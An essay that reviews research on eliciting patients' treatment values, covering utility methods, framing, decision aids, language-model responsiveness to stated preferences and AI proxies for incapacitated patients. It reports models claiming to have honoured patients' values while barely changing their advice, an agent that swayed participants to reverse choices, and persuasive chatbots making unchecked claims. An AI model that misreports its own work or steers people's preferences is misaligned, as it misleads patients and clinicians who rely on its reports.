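Suppose a woman has a chronic heart condition that leaves her breathless. In the standard gamble, an interviewer asks her to choose between living with the condition and taking an imaginary treatment that either restores her to full health or kills her immediately. The interviewer varies the chance of success until she finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 85%, and full health counts as 1 and death as 0, the utility of her condition is

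$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0 = 0.85$$

The time trade-off involves no risk. The interviewer asks the patient how many years in full health would be as good as 10 years with the condition. If she answers 8, the utility is 8/10 = 0.8. Health economists multiply such utilities by years of life to get quality-adjusted life years, which they use to compare treatments.

The gap between 0.85 and 0.8 matters for some decisions but not others. Suppose a real operation would give her an 82% chance of full health and an 18% chance of death, and her life expectancy would stay the same if it succeeded. The operation is worth 0.82 on this scale, so she should decline it according to the standard gamble (0.85) and accept it according to the time trade-off (0.8). In the larynx example, suppose that 60 of 100 patients survive for three years after surgery and 35 after radiation. If only those three years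 count, surgery is better when life without normal speech has a utility above 35/60, or about 0.58. Both 0.85 and 0.8 are above that threshold, so a patient who gives those answers should have surgery whichever method is used.

The standard gamble and the time trade-off produce systematically different utilities. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) asked 97 students to imagine falling ill at 50 and living to 70. For the mildest of three illnesses, the average utility was 0.75 with the standard gamble and 0.665 with the time trade-off. The gap was larger for the other two illnesses.

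One reason is that the standard gamble takes probabilities at face value, while people tend to give small risks too much weight. Someone who overweights a 15% risk of death will demand better odds before she gambles, which raises her score. The time trade-off assumes instead that every year is worth the same. A patient who cares little about distant years will give up the last two easily, which makes her illness look worse than she finds it. (In this experiment, however, correcting for how the students valued years lowered the time trade-off scores.)

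Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, raises both scores. The median student gave losses twice the weight of gains. If the woman with the heart condition does the same, her answer of 8 years means that eight years of better health make up for losing two years of life with the condition, counted double:

$$8(1 - U) = 2 \times 2U$$

This gives a utility of 0.67 instead of 0.8. The same adjustment to the standard gamble gives 0.74 instead of 0.85.

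Lipman and colleagues measured all three tendencies in each student and corrected for them. The averages for the mildest illness fell to 0.506 and 0.492, and the methods no longer differed significantly for any illness. But a version of the correction that used standard formulas for these tendencies left a gap of about 0.1. The students' answers were also noisy, and 29 students gave at least one illness a lower value than another that was at least as bad in every respect.

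It is also debatable whether loss aversion is a mistake that needs correcting, and Lipman and colleagues take no position. If the woman still dreads an early death after thinking it over, the correction removes something she cares about. A system that adjusted her answers without telling her could recommend an operation she had good reason to refuse. It would be better to describe the operation and its risks and ask her about it directly.

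Some values don't fit either method. The experiment had started with 99 students, but the researchers had to exclude two who wouldn't give up any years of life. The time trade-off formula gives such a person's illness a utility of 10/10 = 1, as if it did no harm. The person may be suffering a good deal but believe that nobody should trade away life.

### Living and dying

The wording of the options can also change a patient's choice. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer. Some of them read how many people out of 100 would be alive at each point:

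| | Surgery | Radiation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes how people chose between surgery and radiation after reading the same statistics as either survival or deaths. In the version about deaths, 10 people died during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. Of the 247 people who read about survival, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians, so a doctor who checks a patient's decision may be susceptible to it too.

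Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%. This doesn't establish which wording gives the better answer. Describing the outcomes as deaths may exaggerate patients' fear, or describing them as survival may lead patients to overlook a fear that should affect the choice. In earlier interviews with patients who had operable lung cancer, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) found a strong aversion to the risk of immediate death. When they combined this with the survival data, radiation appeared to be the better treatment for several of the patients.

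A system could show the patient both versions and check whether their choice stays the same. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) recommend testing preferences this way in *Choices, Values, and Frames*. But they report that people who answered two versions of a problem within a few minutes often contradicted themselves, and still wanted to give both answers after rereading the problems. Showing both versions can therefore reveal an unstable preference without resolving it.

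Asking about the patient's aims may help more. Someone who mainly wants to be at her daughter's graduation next year has a better chance with radiation, since 77 of 100 people are alive after a year, compared with 68 after surgery. Someone who wants to see a young child through primary school has a better chance with surgery. These reasons hold whether the statistics count the living or the dead. The figures are more than 40 years old, so a patient today would need current ones.

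### Decision aids

Patient decision aids are pamphlets, videos and websites that describe the options for a particular decision, give the benefits and harms of each, and help people work out what matters most to them. In the latest Cochrane review of these aids, Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, combined 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 different decisions, and the search for them ended in March 2022. Compared with usual care, the main results were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

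| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice that fits the person's informed values | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | 9,377 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | 7,796 |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 | 25,492 |
| Uncertainty about one's own values | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 | 11,880 |
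| Passive role, with the clinician in control | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 | 4,348 |
| Regret about the decision | No significant difference | 22 | 3,707 |

The first result implies that if 40 of 100 people would make a choice that fits their values under usual care, about 70 would do so with an aid. Stacey and colleagues have only moderate confidence in this result, because few of the trials measured it, but they are more confident about the other results in the table. Consultations were 1.5 minutes longer when patients used an aid during the visit, and their length did not differ significantly when patients used it beforehand.

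"Regret" here is a feeling that people report afterwards, not a measure of how good the choice was. A patient may be content with a poor choice because she never learns how the alternative would have turned out. None of the trials measured whether people's health turned out as they had hoped, a gap also noted in NZ Doctor's summary of the review.

The trials compared whole decision aids with usual care, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from the questions about values and how much from better information. They are also only indirect evidence for chatbots. Clinicians can check in advance that a pamphlet gives both the survival rate and the death rate, but a chatbot writes new sentences for each patient, and any of them could influence the patient's choice.

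### Do models act on what patients value?

Eliciting a patient's values is useful only if they can change the recommendation. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether they do with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models acted as assistants to a physician and read two cases based on notes about patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

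Basu ran each case under 13 conditions. In one, the patient stated no preference. In each of the other 12, the patient made one statement, and these statements formed six opposing pairs. Each model gave a recommendation and rated its aggressiveness from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). The table shows how far the scores moved from the condition with no stated preference, averaged over the models, as a share of the scale's 4-point range.

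| Subject | Statement | Shift | Opposing statement | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Wants to hear all the options and decide | 16% | Wants the doctor to say what to do | 3% |
| Quality or length of life | Quality matters more | 22% | Wants to live as long as possible despite side effects | 34% |
| Risk | Will take more risk for a better result | 34% | Wants the safest option even if it helps less | 28% |
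| Effort | Can manage a complex plan with frequent visits | 19% | Needs a simple plan because of work and caregiving | 13% |
| Cost | Cost doesn't matter | 13% | Wants cheaper options where reasonable | 6% |
| Type of treatment | Wants natural and non-drug approaches first | 25% | Wants conventional treatment | 13% |

For eight of the 12 statements, Basu specified in advance whether the score should go up or down. The other four concerned who decides and how much effort the patient could manage. The models differed both in where they started and in how far they moved:

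| Model | Score with no stated preference | Average shift | Moved in the expected direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |

A doctor whose patient hasn't stated her values could therefore get quite different advice depending on the model. The gap was widest for the patient with chest discomfort, where GPT-5.2 scored its advice at 4 and Claude and Gemini scored theirs at 2. Basu's work responds to a proposal for labels that would disclose a medical model's default values, much as food labels list nutrients. A single label for GPT-5.2 would have been misleading, because it scored 3 on the cancer case rather than 4.

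All four models reported acknowledging the patient's values in every trial with a stated preference, but their scores moved by an average of only 0.13 to 0.27 of the possible range. The paper also describes these shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which doesn't fit its own figures. The average shifts were 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4, or 13% to 27%. The lower percentages result from dividing by 4 twice.

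The 100% means little in any case, because the instructions told the models to take any stated values into account and to fill in a true-or-false field on whether they had done so. A doctor who reads that the advice reflects her patient's values should check what the model would have recommended without those values.

### How much should the advice change?

Basu describes the shifts as modest, but it's hard to say how large they should have been. A score can move by the full 4 points only if it starts at one end of the scale. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so they could move down by only one point when a patient wanted less treatment, which makes them look unresponsive to such patients. Of the five times these two models failed to move in the expected direction, four were for statements that called for a lower score.

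A larger shift isn't always better. DeepSeek's score changed by an average of 1.5 points when the patient asked to hear all the options and decide for herself, although she had said nothing about how much treatment she wanted. This raised DeepSeek's average shift, which was the highest of the four models. And if the patient with chest discomfort might be having a heart attack, a preference for natural remedies shouldn't change the advice to get urgent tests. No clinician judged how much each statement should change the recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether a small shift was correct or a failure to account for the patient's values.

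Basu also tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the chest discomfort case. Telling the model to list the patient's values before making a recommendation didn't help. Its average shift fell from 0.167 to 0.146. With 12 statements and a range of 4 points, the total movement fell from 8 points to 7, which is too small a difference to show that listing values does harm.

Two other methods seemed slightly better. In one, the model scored each treatment against several criteria, and in the other it first reported its own default values. Both raised the average shift to 0.229, or 11 points in total, and increased the number of statements with the expected effect from four to five out of eight. None of the changes was statistically significant. A sixth method, in which a second prompt checked the advice against the patient's values, couldn't have had any effect because the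 model never received the result of the check.

Basu presents this as a pilot study. It used two cases and one run per condition, and the models scored their own advice. A model might change its score without changing the treatment it recommends, or the reverse. Newer models have also replaced most of the ones Basu tested. Basu plans a larger version with 20 to 30 cases, repeated runs and clinicians who judge the recommendations without knowing which condition produced them. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) instead measures values from clinical decisions.

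### Studies with patients

In Basu's experiment, the prompt already contained the patient's values. Fewer studies require a model to elicit them from real patients. The largest recent trial of a related system, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. The researchers offered the trial to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App.

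Participants who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared for the visit and confident about what to ask. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations judged them more comprehensive than those with the ordinary chatbot, better suited to each patient's health, and about as safe. This is encouraging, since a patient who arrives with questions ready is more likely to raise what matters to her. But participants answered the survey immediately after the conversation, so we can't tell from their answers whether they later got treatment that fitted their values.

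*Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (2026) describes ED GOAL-AI, a voice system that holds short, structured conversations about values with older patients in an emergency department. The conversations are based on a method that clinicians already use. The researchers wanted to know whether this is feasible, whether patients accept it, and whether patients feel as heard as they do with a clinician. They don't assume that an AI system should have such conversations, and they warn that language models can produce inappropriate follow-up questions and repetitive or false statements. These errors could be particularly harmful when seriously ill patients are discussing what they want from the time they have left.

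Whether patients feel heard is worth measuring, but a patient can feel heard by a system that has misunderstood her. She might find it kind and patient even though it records that she wants "everything done", when she meant that she wants good pain relief. A stronger trial would have the system summarize her values and ask her to correct the summary, and would then compare her treatment with the corrected version.

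### When the patient wants the doctor to decide

Some patients don't want to choose. In one of Basu's statements, the patient tells the doctor, "I trust your judgment; please tell me what to do and keep options simple." Three of the four models didn't change their scores. That may be the right response, since the patient hasn't asked for more or less treatment. The scores don't measure whether the models kept the options simple.

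In this situation, however, the model's default has more influence than usual. If the doctor passes on the advice unchanged, a patient with chest discomfort gets a recommendation with a score of 4 from one model and 2 from another. She trusted her doctor's judgment and may not know that a model was involved. Her statement authorizes the doctor to recommend a treatment, but it can hardly be read as permission for a software company's default to settle how much risk she takes.

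A patient can let her doctor choose the treatment and still decide what it should achieve. A singer with cancer of the larynx might say "you decide" because she finds the survival figures frightening. Her doctor still needs to know how much her voice means to her, and can find out by asking about her life and work without making her compare treatments. The doctor can then say, "I suggest radiation, because you told me that singing matters more to you than anything else." Giving the reason makes it easy for her to object if the doctor has misunderstood, and she still has to consent to the treatment.

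Her reason for not choosing matters too. If she is exhausted, she may want to decide next week, and she can be asked then if the treatment can safely wait. If she thinks there is only one sensible treatment, she needs to know that there are two. But if she understands this and would still rather have her doctor choose, more questions about trade-offs would only burden her.

Common measures of good care can penalize a system for respecting a patient's wish not to choose. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health chatbots, rewards chatbots that involve patients in choosing between alternatives "rather than deciding for them". The Cochrane review likewise treats a fall in the number of passive patients as a benefit. Both make sense as a default, since many patients are passive because nobody has explained their options, but neither distinguishes these patients from those who have heard the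 options and asked not to choose.

When a chatbot deals with patients directly, there may be no doctor in the conversation. If the singer tells it to decide, it shouldn't take on the doctor's role. It can ask what matters to her, write down her answer in words she recognizes, and pass it to the clinician who will make the recommendation.

### When a value rests on a mistake

Suppose a woman with lung cancer refuses radiation because she wants to be able to hug her grandchildren and believes the treatment would make her radioactive. Nobody has grounds to correct her wish to stay close to them, but her belief about the treatment is false for radiation from an external machine. A system that recorded only "refuses radiation" would treat the mistake as a value and might steer her toward an operation with a higher risk of immediate death.

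Basu's test would reward this kind of error. If a patient asks for natural approaches first because she wrongly thinks that a drug is addictive, a model that recommends less medication shifts in the expected direction and scores well. Another patient could make the same request because she dislikes taking pills, and for her the shift might be right. A model can't tell from the request alone which reason applies, so it should ask before it changes its advice.

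"I prefer the safest option" also needs a follow-up question. In the lung cancer figures from 1982, radiation is safer for the first year, but surgery leaves more people alive after five. The patient may not realize that the safest option depends on the time frame. A model that lowers surgery's score whenever a patient asks for safety gives priority to the first year without checking that this is what she meant.

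A system can test whether a preference depends on a mistaken belief by correcting the belief and asking again. It might tell the woman that external radiation wouldn't endanger her grandchildren, then ask whether she would consider it. If she would, her refusal came from the mistake. If she still refuses, she may have another reason she hasn't mentioned, such as the daily trips to hospital, or she may not believe the correction. A doctor she knows may be better able to find out which.

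Correcting the patient's mistake can itself steer her decision. A system that corrects her mistake about the grandchildren could still describe radiation only in terms of survival, or correct only the mistakes that count against its recommendation. If she also believes that radiation always cures lung cancer, the system should correct that too, even if it makes her less likely to agree to the treatment.

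The system also has to get its own facts right. Some cancer treatments place a radioactive source inside the body, and patients may then have to limit close contact with small children for a while. If the woman's doctor had proposed one of these treatments, her worry would have been reasonable and the chatbot would have been mistaken.

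## Medicine: deciding for patients who can no longer be asked

A doctor can tell a woman with lung cancer that external radiation won't endanger her grandchildren, then ask again what she wants. If she is unconscious, someone else has to decide. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make key decisions when they need to be made.

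Advance care planning lets people state their wishes while they still can. They discuss what matters to them with relatives and clinicians, and may write an advance directive, which says what treatment they would want or who should decide for them. Only about 30% of adults in the United States take part, according to *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020). A directive may also not cover the situation that arises. The first directives, known as living wills, were often too vague or too specific to influence care.

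### Substituted judgment and best interests

When an advance directive covers the situation, it normally comes first. Otherwise, the usual standard is substituted judgment, under which a relative or other surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, the surrogate applies the best-interests standard and chooses the option that would benefit the patient most.

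*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial nutrition. She had no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Better predictions help only to answer the question, and some surrogates reject the moral claim. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of an algorithm that predicts patients' wishes. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according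 to the patient's best interests.

### How well relatives predict

Researchers usually test surrogates by asking patients whether they would want treatments such as CPR or a ventilator in a hypothetical illness, then asking the surrogates to guess each answer. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 such studies, which covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that the surrogates were right 68% of the time (95% interval 63% to 72%). They were right more often about scenarios involving the patient's current health (79%) than about those involving dementia (58%), which is a common reason for needing a surrogate.

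Earp and colleagues call surrogates only slightly better than chance. If patients accepted and refused treatment equally often, the surrogates' 68% accuracy would be clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. But high accuracy can also mean very little. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Always guessing yes would have been right 97.5% of the time, because 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug.

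Perfect accuracy isn't a realistic target either. The repeated kidney surveys showed that people don't always give the same answer twice, so even a wife who knew her husband's views thoroughly would sometimes fail to predict the answer he gave that day.

The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that the 2006 review found that prior discussion made no significant difference. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes two older studies that found a benefit. In one, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate, and in the other, so were surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. The content of the conversation probably matters. If a father tells his daughter only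 that he doesn't want to be a burden, she still doesn't know whether he would accept a week on a ventilator.

### Training an AI proxy

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people in Singapore train an AI agent to make resuscitation decisions for them. Participants entered their goals for care and the activities that made their lives meaningful, then rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to a patient with weeks to live whose relatives disagreed about CPR. In each, they made their own choice before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons, then gave feedback. The agent ran on GPT-4o and used only the latest round of answers, so the training was simulated.

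Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those they had first chosen the opposite of what it recommended and then accepted its answer, so the agreement rate doesn't measure how well it predicted their choices. The agent matched the original choice in 56 cases (75%), and its training may have contributed little to that result. A count from the paper's results shows that the agent matched 44 of the 60 choices in the last four rounds, while repeating each participant's previous choice would have matched 43.

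Sim and colleagues take the nine reversals as a sign that the agent influenced the participants. Some may have realized that their first choice didn't fit their goals, while others may have deferred to a fluent explanation. One woman said the agent gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". She may have recognized a view she already held or adopted the agent's, and nobody could ask her which if she later lost the ability to speak.

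Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one preference between rounds. One lowered her ratings for both pain and cost from 5 to 1 after the scenario about moving to a nursing home.

Participants disagreed about how much the agent should decide. One would trust it over a doctor, and sometimes over relatives who "want you to live no matter what". Another, whose husband had died, knew that CPR isn't very effective but chose it in most scenarios because she wanted her children to know they had tried. The agent got two of her five choices wrong.

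Others refused to hand over the decision. One man agreed with the agent in four scenarios but said a decision about life support was too painful for a bot to make. Another participant trusted only the doctor. A third trusted the agent because she had trained it, but wanted a human witness. Some also objected to yes-or-no answers, since they would want CPR under some conditions and not others. Evidently, people can agree with an agent's recommendations without wanting it to act on them. Sim and colleagues favor limiting the agent to presenting the person's wishes and reasons to relatives and doctors.

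### A model of one patient

Earp and colleagues propose a way to estimate the wishes of patients like S, who left no instructions. It builds on the patient preference predictor proposed by Annette Rid and David Wendler, which would survey the public about hypothetical treatments and predict a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age and gender. The personalized version would work as follows:

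1. While they still have capacity, people give permission to use their data and exclude anything they don't want used, such as old social media posts. If they never did this, a surrogate might give permission.
2. Developers collect the person's emails, posts and health records, and ideally their answers to questionnaires or choice tasks about treatment. Relatives can contribute answers too.
3. Developers fine-tune a language model on this material, which means training it further so that its output reflects the person. They can give medical answers more weight than a shopping history by repeating them more often in training.
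4. If the person loses capacity, the model predicts what treatment they would want, how they would want others to decide, and how certain they would be.
5. The surrogate and clinicians consider the prediction alongside other evidence and make the decision.

For example, most women like S might refuse tube feeding, while her own writing suggests she would want it. The model could then predict her wishes correctly when a survey of similar women would not.

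In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to the many critics of this proposal. Some of the objections concern consent. Funer and Hempeler argue that writing an advance directive is an act of choice as well as good evidence of what a patient wants, and that a prediction from emails can't be such an act, however accurate it is. Earp and colleagues accept that explicit wishes come first and intend the predictor for patients who left none. They also point out that people can consent to the use of their data.

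Permission to analyze a patient's emails doesn't authorize doctors to withdraw her feeding tube. She could also state in advance that a prediction of her wishes based on those emails should guide her doctors. That would give the prediction some authority, much as appointing her husband gives him authority over decisions she has never considered.

The model might also copy group patterns. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox suggest that even after fine-tuning, it could fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues see this as a technical problem that developers can address by adjusting the training, and quote another commentator's advice: "let's build them and find out". But an average accuracy score wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model that gave everyone the majority's answer would be right about the majority. Researchers would need to check its predictions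 for people with unusual wishes.

Critics also say that wishes change, and that people are poor judges of what they will want. Earp and colleagues reply that directives and relatives' memories have the same weakness, and that a model could include data from the patient's last few weeks. In an example they use, the model cites an email from 1990 in which a man called John said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. They call this relevant but not decisive. Recent data help only if they reflect a change of mind, and John could have changed his mind without writing about it again.

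A correct prediction is also hard to define. Earp and colleagues don't want the model to reproduce choices driven by irrational fear. They would still consider giving intravenous drugs consistent with a patient's values if the patient had refused them only because of a morbid fear of needles. This seems reasonable, but it makes the model harder to test. Researchers can compare a prediction with what people say they would choose, but not with what they would choose if they acted on their deeper values. If a prediction contradicted a patient's stated refusal, the model's defenders could claim that the prediction reflected the patient's deeper values.

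### The first test of accuracy

As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed or formally tested their own prototype. The closest test so far comes from a team that includes their critics Starke and Jox. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict individual preferences about treatment after cardiac arrest, with an average accuracy of 70.6%. The model did at least as well as participants' relatives, according to *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, a notice from the Technical University of Munich.

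How good an accuracy of 70.6% is depends partly on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, always predicting yes would have been right 65% of the time. The test also didn't use a language model fine-tuned on personal writing, so it can't show whether emails and posts would improve predictions.

Earp and colleagues suggest that accuracy of about 85% may be possible. They cite an experiment in which language models interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and then simulated them. But that 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers when they took the same survey twice. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a model at 85% of that level would match 68% of their answers. The questions were about general social attitudes, not life support. The models also learned from interviews, so the result is better evidence for asking people questions than for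 searching their old messages.

### Fairness in do-not-resuscitate decisions

A do-not-resuscitate order tells staff not to attempt CPR. In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, Ahmad (2025) argues that a mistaken order is worse than a mistaken decision to treat, because it can irreversibly deny treatment to someone who wanted it. Ahmad suggests training models with a heavier penalty for mistaken orders. If a mistaken order is nine times as bad as mistaken treatment, a model should recommend an order only when it is more than 90% sure that the patient would refuse CPR.

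The penalty shouldn't be unlimited, since unwanted treatment also does harm. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients thought that needing a breathing tube to live was as bad as death or worse.

In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. Ahmad attributes this to both historical mistrust and cultural differences in what patients want. A model trained on hospital records could learn the pattern without learning the reasons. Forcing it to recommend these orders at equal rates across groups wouldn't solve the problem, because some of the additional orders might go to patients who want CPR. The surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* had related concerns, including that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive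 care.

Patients' records may not show what they wanted. In a BMJ blog post, a team planning a resuscitation predictor asks whether to train it on the instructions in patients' records or on those patients would have wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences agreed with the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. A model trained on such orders would learn what hospitals do rather than what patients want.

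Good data can still produce an unfair pattern of errors. McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues imagine a system called CareDecider that predicts the wishes of a woman in a coma. She had described herself as strongly religious, and 97% of strongly religious users want life-sustaining treatment whatever the circumstances. CareDecider predicts with 94% confidence that she wants it too. If it made the same prediction for 1,000 such patients, it would be right for roughly 970, and the other 30 or so would all be religious people who would have refused treatment.

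### Asking early or inferring later

McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues also imagine PrefList, which could use the same model as CareDecider but only to choose questions. In their example, a 73-year-old man whose lung cancer is in remission answers the standard questions about his wishes. PrefList then asks whether his wishes would change if he had a year to live, and then a month. His doctors see his answers but no prediction. A biased model could still cause harm by choosing questions that don't suit him, and this would be harder to notice than a wrong prediction.

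Funer and Hempeler want developers to put at least as much effort into helping people choose in advance as into predicting their wishes later. But so far, AI research on advance care planning has mostly tried to identify patients who might benefit from it. This was a subject of 39 of the 41 studies reviewed by Arioz, Allsop and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning*. Only ten dealt with starting the conversation and eight with recording or sharing its results.

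The case for advance care planning is weaker in practice than in principle. Earp and colleagues cite a research summary that found no evidence that planning influences end-of-life decisions or makes care fit patients' goals better. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge that planning has a mixed record but think digital tools could help. *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial of one such tool with 60 relatives of care home residents in Hong Kong. The trial will measure whether the relatives become readier to discuss and document the residents' wishes, but not whether they predict those wishes more accurately.

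A relative can know a patient's wishes and still fail to convey them. One of Sim and colleagues' participants knew that his mother wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her final hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. A clear statement from her could have helped in a way that a better prediction of her wishes couldn't, because he already knew them.

An interview held in advance and a prediction from data can justify different things:

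| Evidence | What it shows | What it can justify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An informed directive that covers the situation | What the patient chose | Following it, unless the patient later changed their mind |
| An advance interview about the patient's values | What mattered to the patient, and why | Choosing a treatment that fits those reasons |
| A prediction from the patient's own records | What the patient would probably have chosen | Questioning a relative's guess, or helping to decide when nobody knew the patient |
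| A prediction from similar people | What people like the patient tend to choose | A provisional guess when there is no better evidence |

This order assumes the interview was done well. One of Sim and colleagues' participants said she would accept CPR if she assumed she would return to normal, but not if she would spend the rest of her life on a tube in intensive care. A hurried form that recorded only that she would accept CPR could be worse evidence than years of consistent remarks to her family.

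### When past and present wishes conflict

Suppose a retired teacher writes that she doesn't want antibiotics once dementia stops her from recognizing her children. Years later she no longer recognizes them, but she enjoys music and sitting in the garden. She gets pneumonia and tells a nurse that she wants to get better.

The case for following her directive is that she wrote it for this situation, while she understood what she was giving up. If seeming content were enough to cancel it, she would have had no way to make a binding choice about life with dementia. But she may have expected misery that she doesn't feel, and she is the one who would now die. Earp and colleagues write that the current attitudes of patients without capacity may deserve consideration in their own right, not only as clues to what those patients used to think.

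Ahmad warns of a "frozen self" error, in which a system treats outdated values as current. If a patient changed her mind while she still had capacity, her later wish should replace the earlier one, and a system that followed the earlier wish would be making this error. The teacher's case is harder because she may have forgotten the directive without reconsidering it. A preference predictor wouldn't help much, since the directive already records what she wanted before her dementia.

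Her doctors should first check whether she can make this particular decision, because people with dementia don't lose every ability at once. If the infection has made her more confused than usual, she may be able to say more after a few days of treatment. Doctors can stop antibiotics later if they start them now, but she could die of pneumonia if they wait. Treating her while they find out more would still go against her directive, though, and might cure her before anyone had decided whether she should be treated.

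When she was planning, an interviewer could have asked, "If you later seem happy and ask for treatment, should we follow what you say now or what you say then?" A model trained on her emails might guess her answer, but it couldn't give doctors her permission to overrule her later wishes. Even with her written permission, the nurse might reasonably refuse to withhold antibiotics from a woman who is asking to get better.

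## What a safe elicitation system would require

An interview held years earlier could help the retired teacher's doctors only if its questions hadn't pushed her toward an answer, its record still reflected her wishes, and someone with the authority to act on it did so. Similar problems came up in software and law. Together, these problems suggest six requirements for a safe system, some of which already have a basis in law.

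| Requirement | Failure it prevents | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions don't steer | The system shapes a preference, then records it as the person's own | Experiments |
| Disclosure is limited and protected | People's answers are used against them | Law protects some disclosures; limiting the questions is an inference |
| People can check, correct and withdraw the record, and it expires | The system acts on a mistaken or outdated wish | Law gives some of these rights; expiry is an inference |
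| The decision depends on the answers | The interview makes no difference | Experiments show the failure; the requirement is an inference |
| A competent and authorized person decides | Nobody with the right or the knowledge to decide has done so | Law |
| Tests use real people, including difficult ones | The system works only for ideal users | Experiments; including evasive people is an inference |

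### Questions that don't steer

The best measurements of how much a chatbot can change people's opinions come from experiments in which researchers told it to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

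The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Persuasion tracked the total number of claims more closely than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

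Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring for political opinions, but a patient may have an operation before the effect fades.

An elicitation system has no instruction to persuade, which may make a large difference to how much it influences people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody, and neither kind of advice changed the donations. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave a model a strategy for raising donations from a £1 bonus, the model increased donations by 21 percentage points, while professional fundraisers increased them by 7. The difference in stakes could also explain some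 of the contrast.

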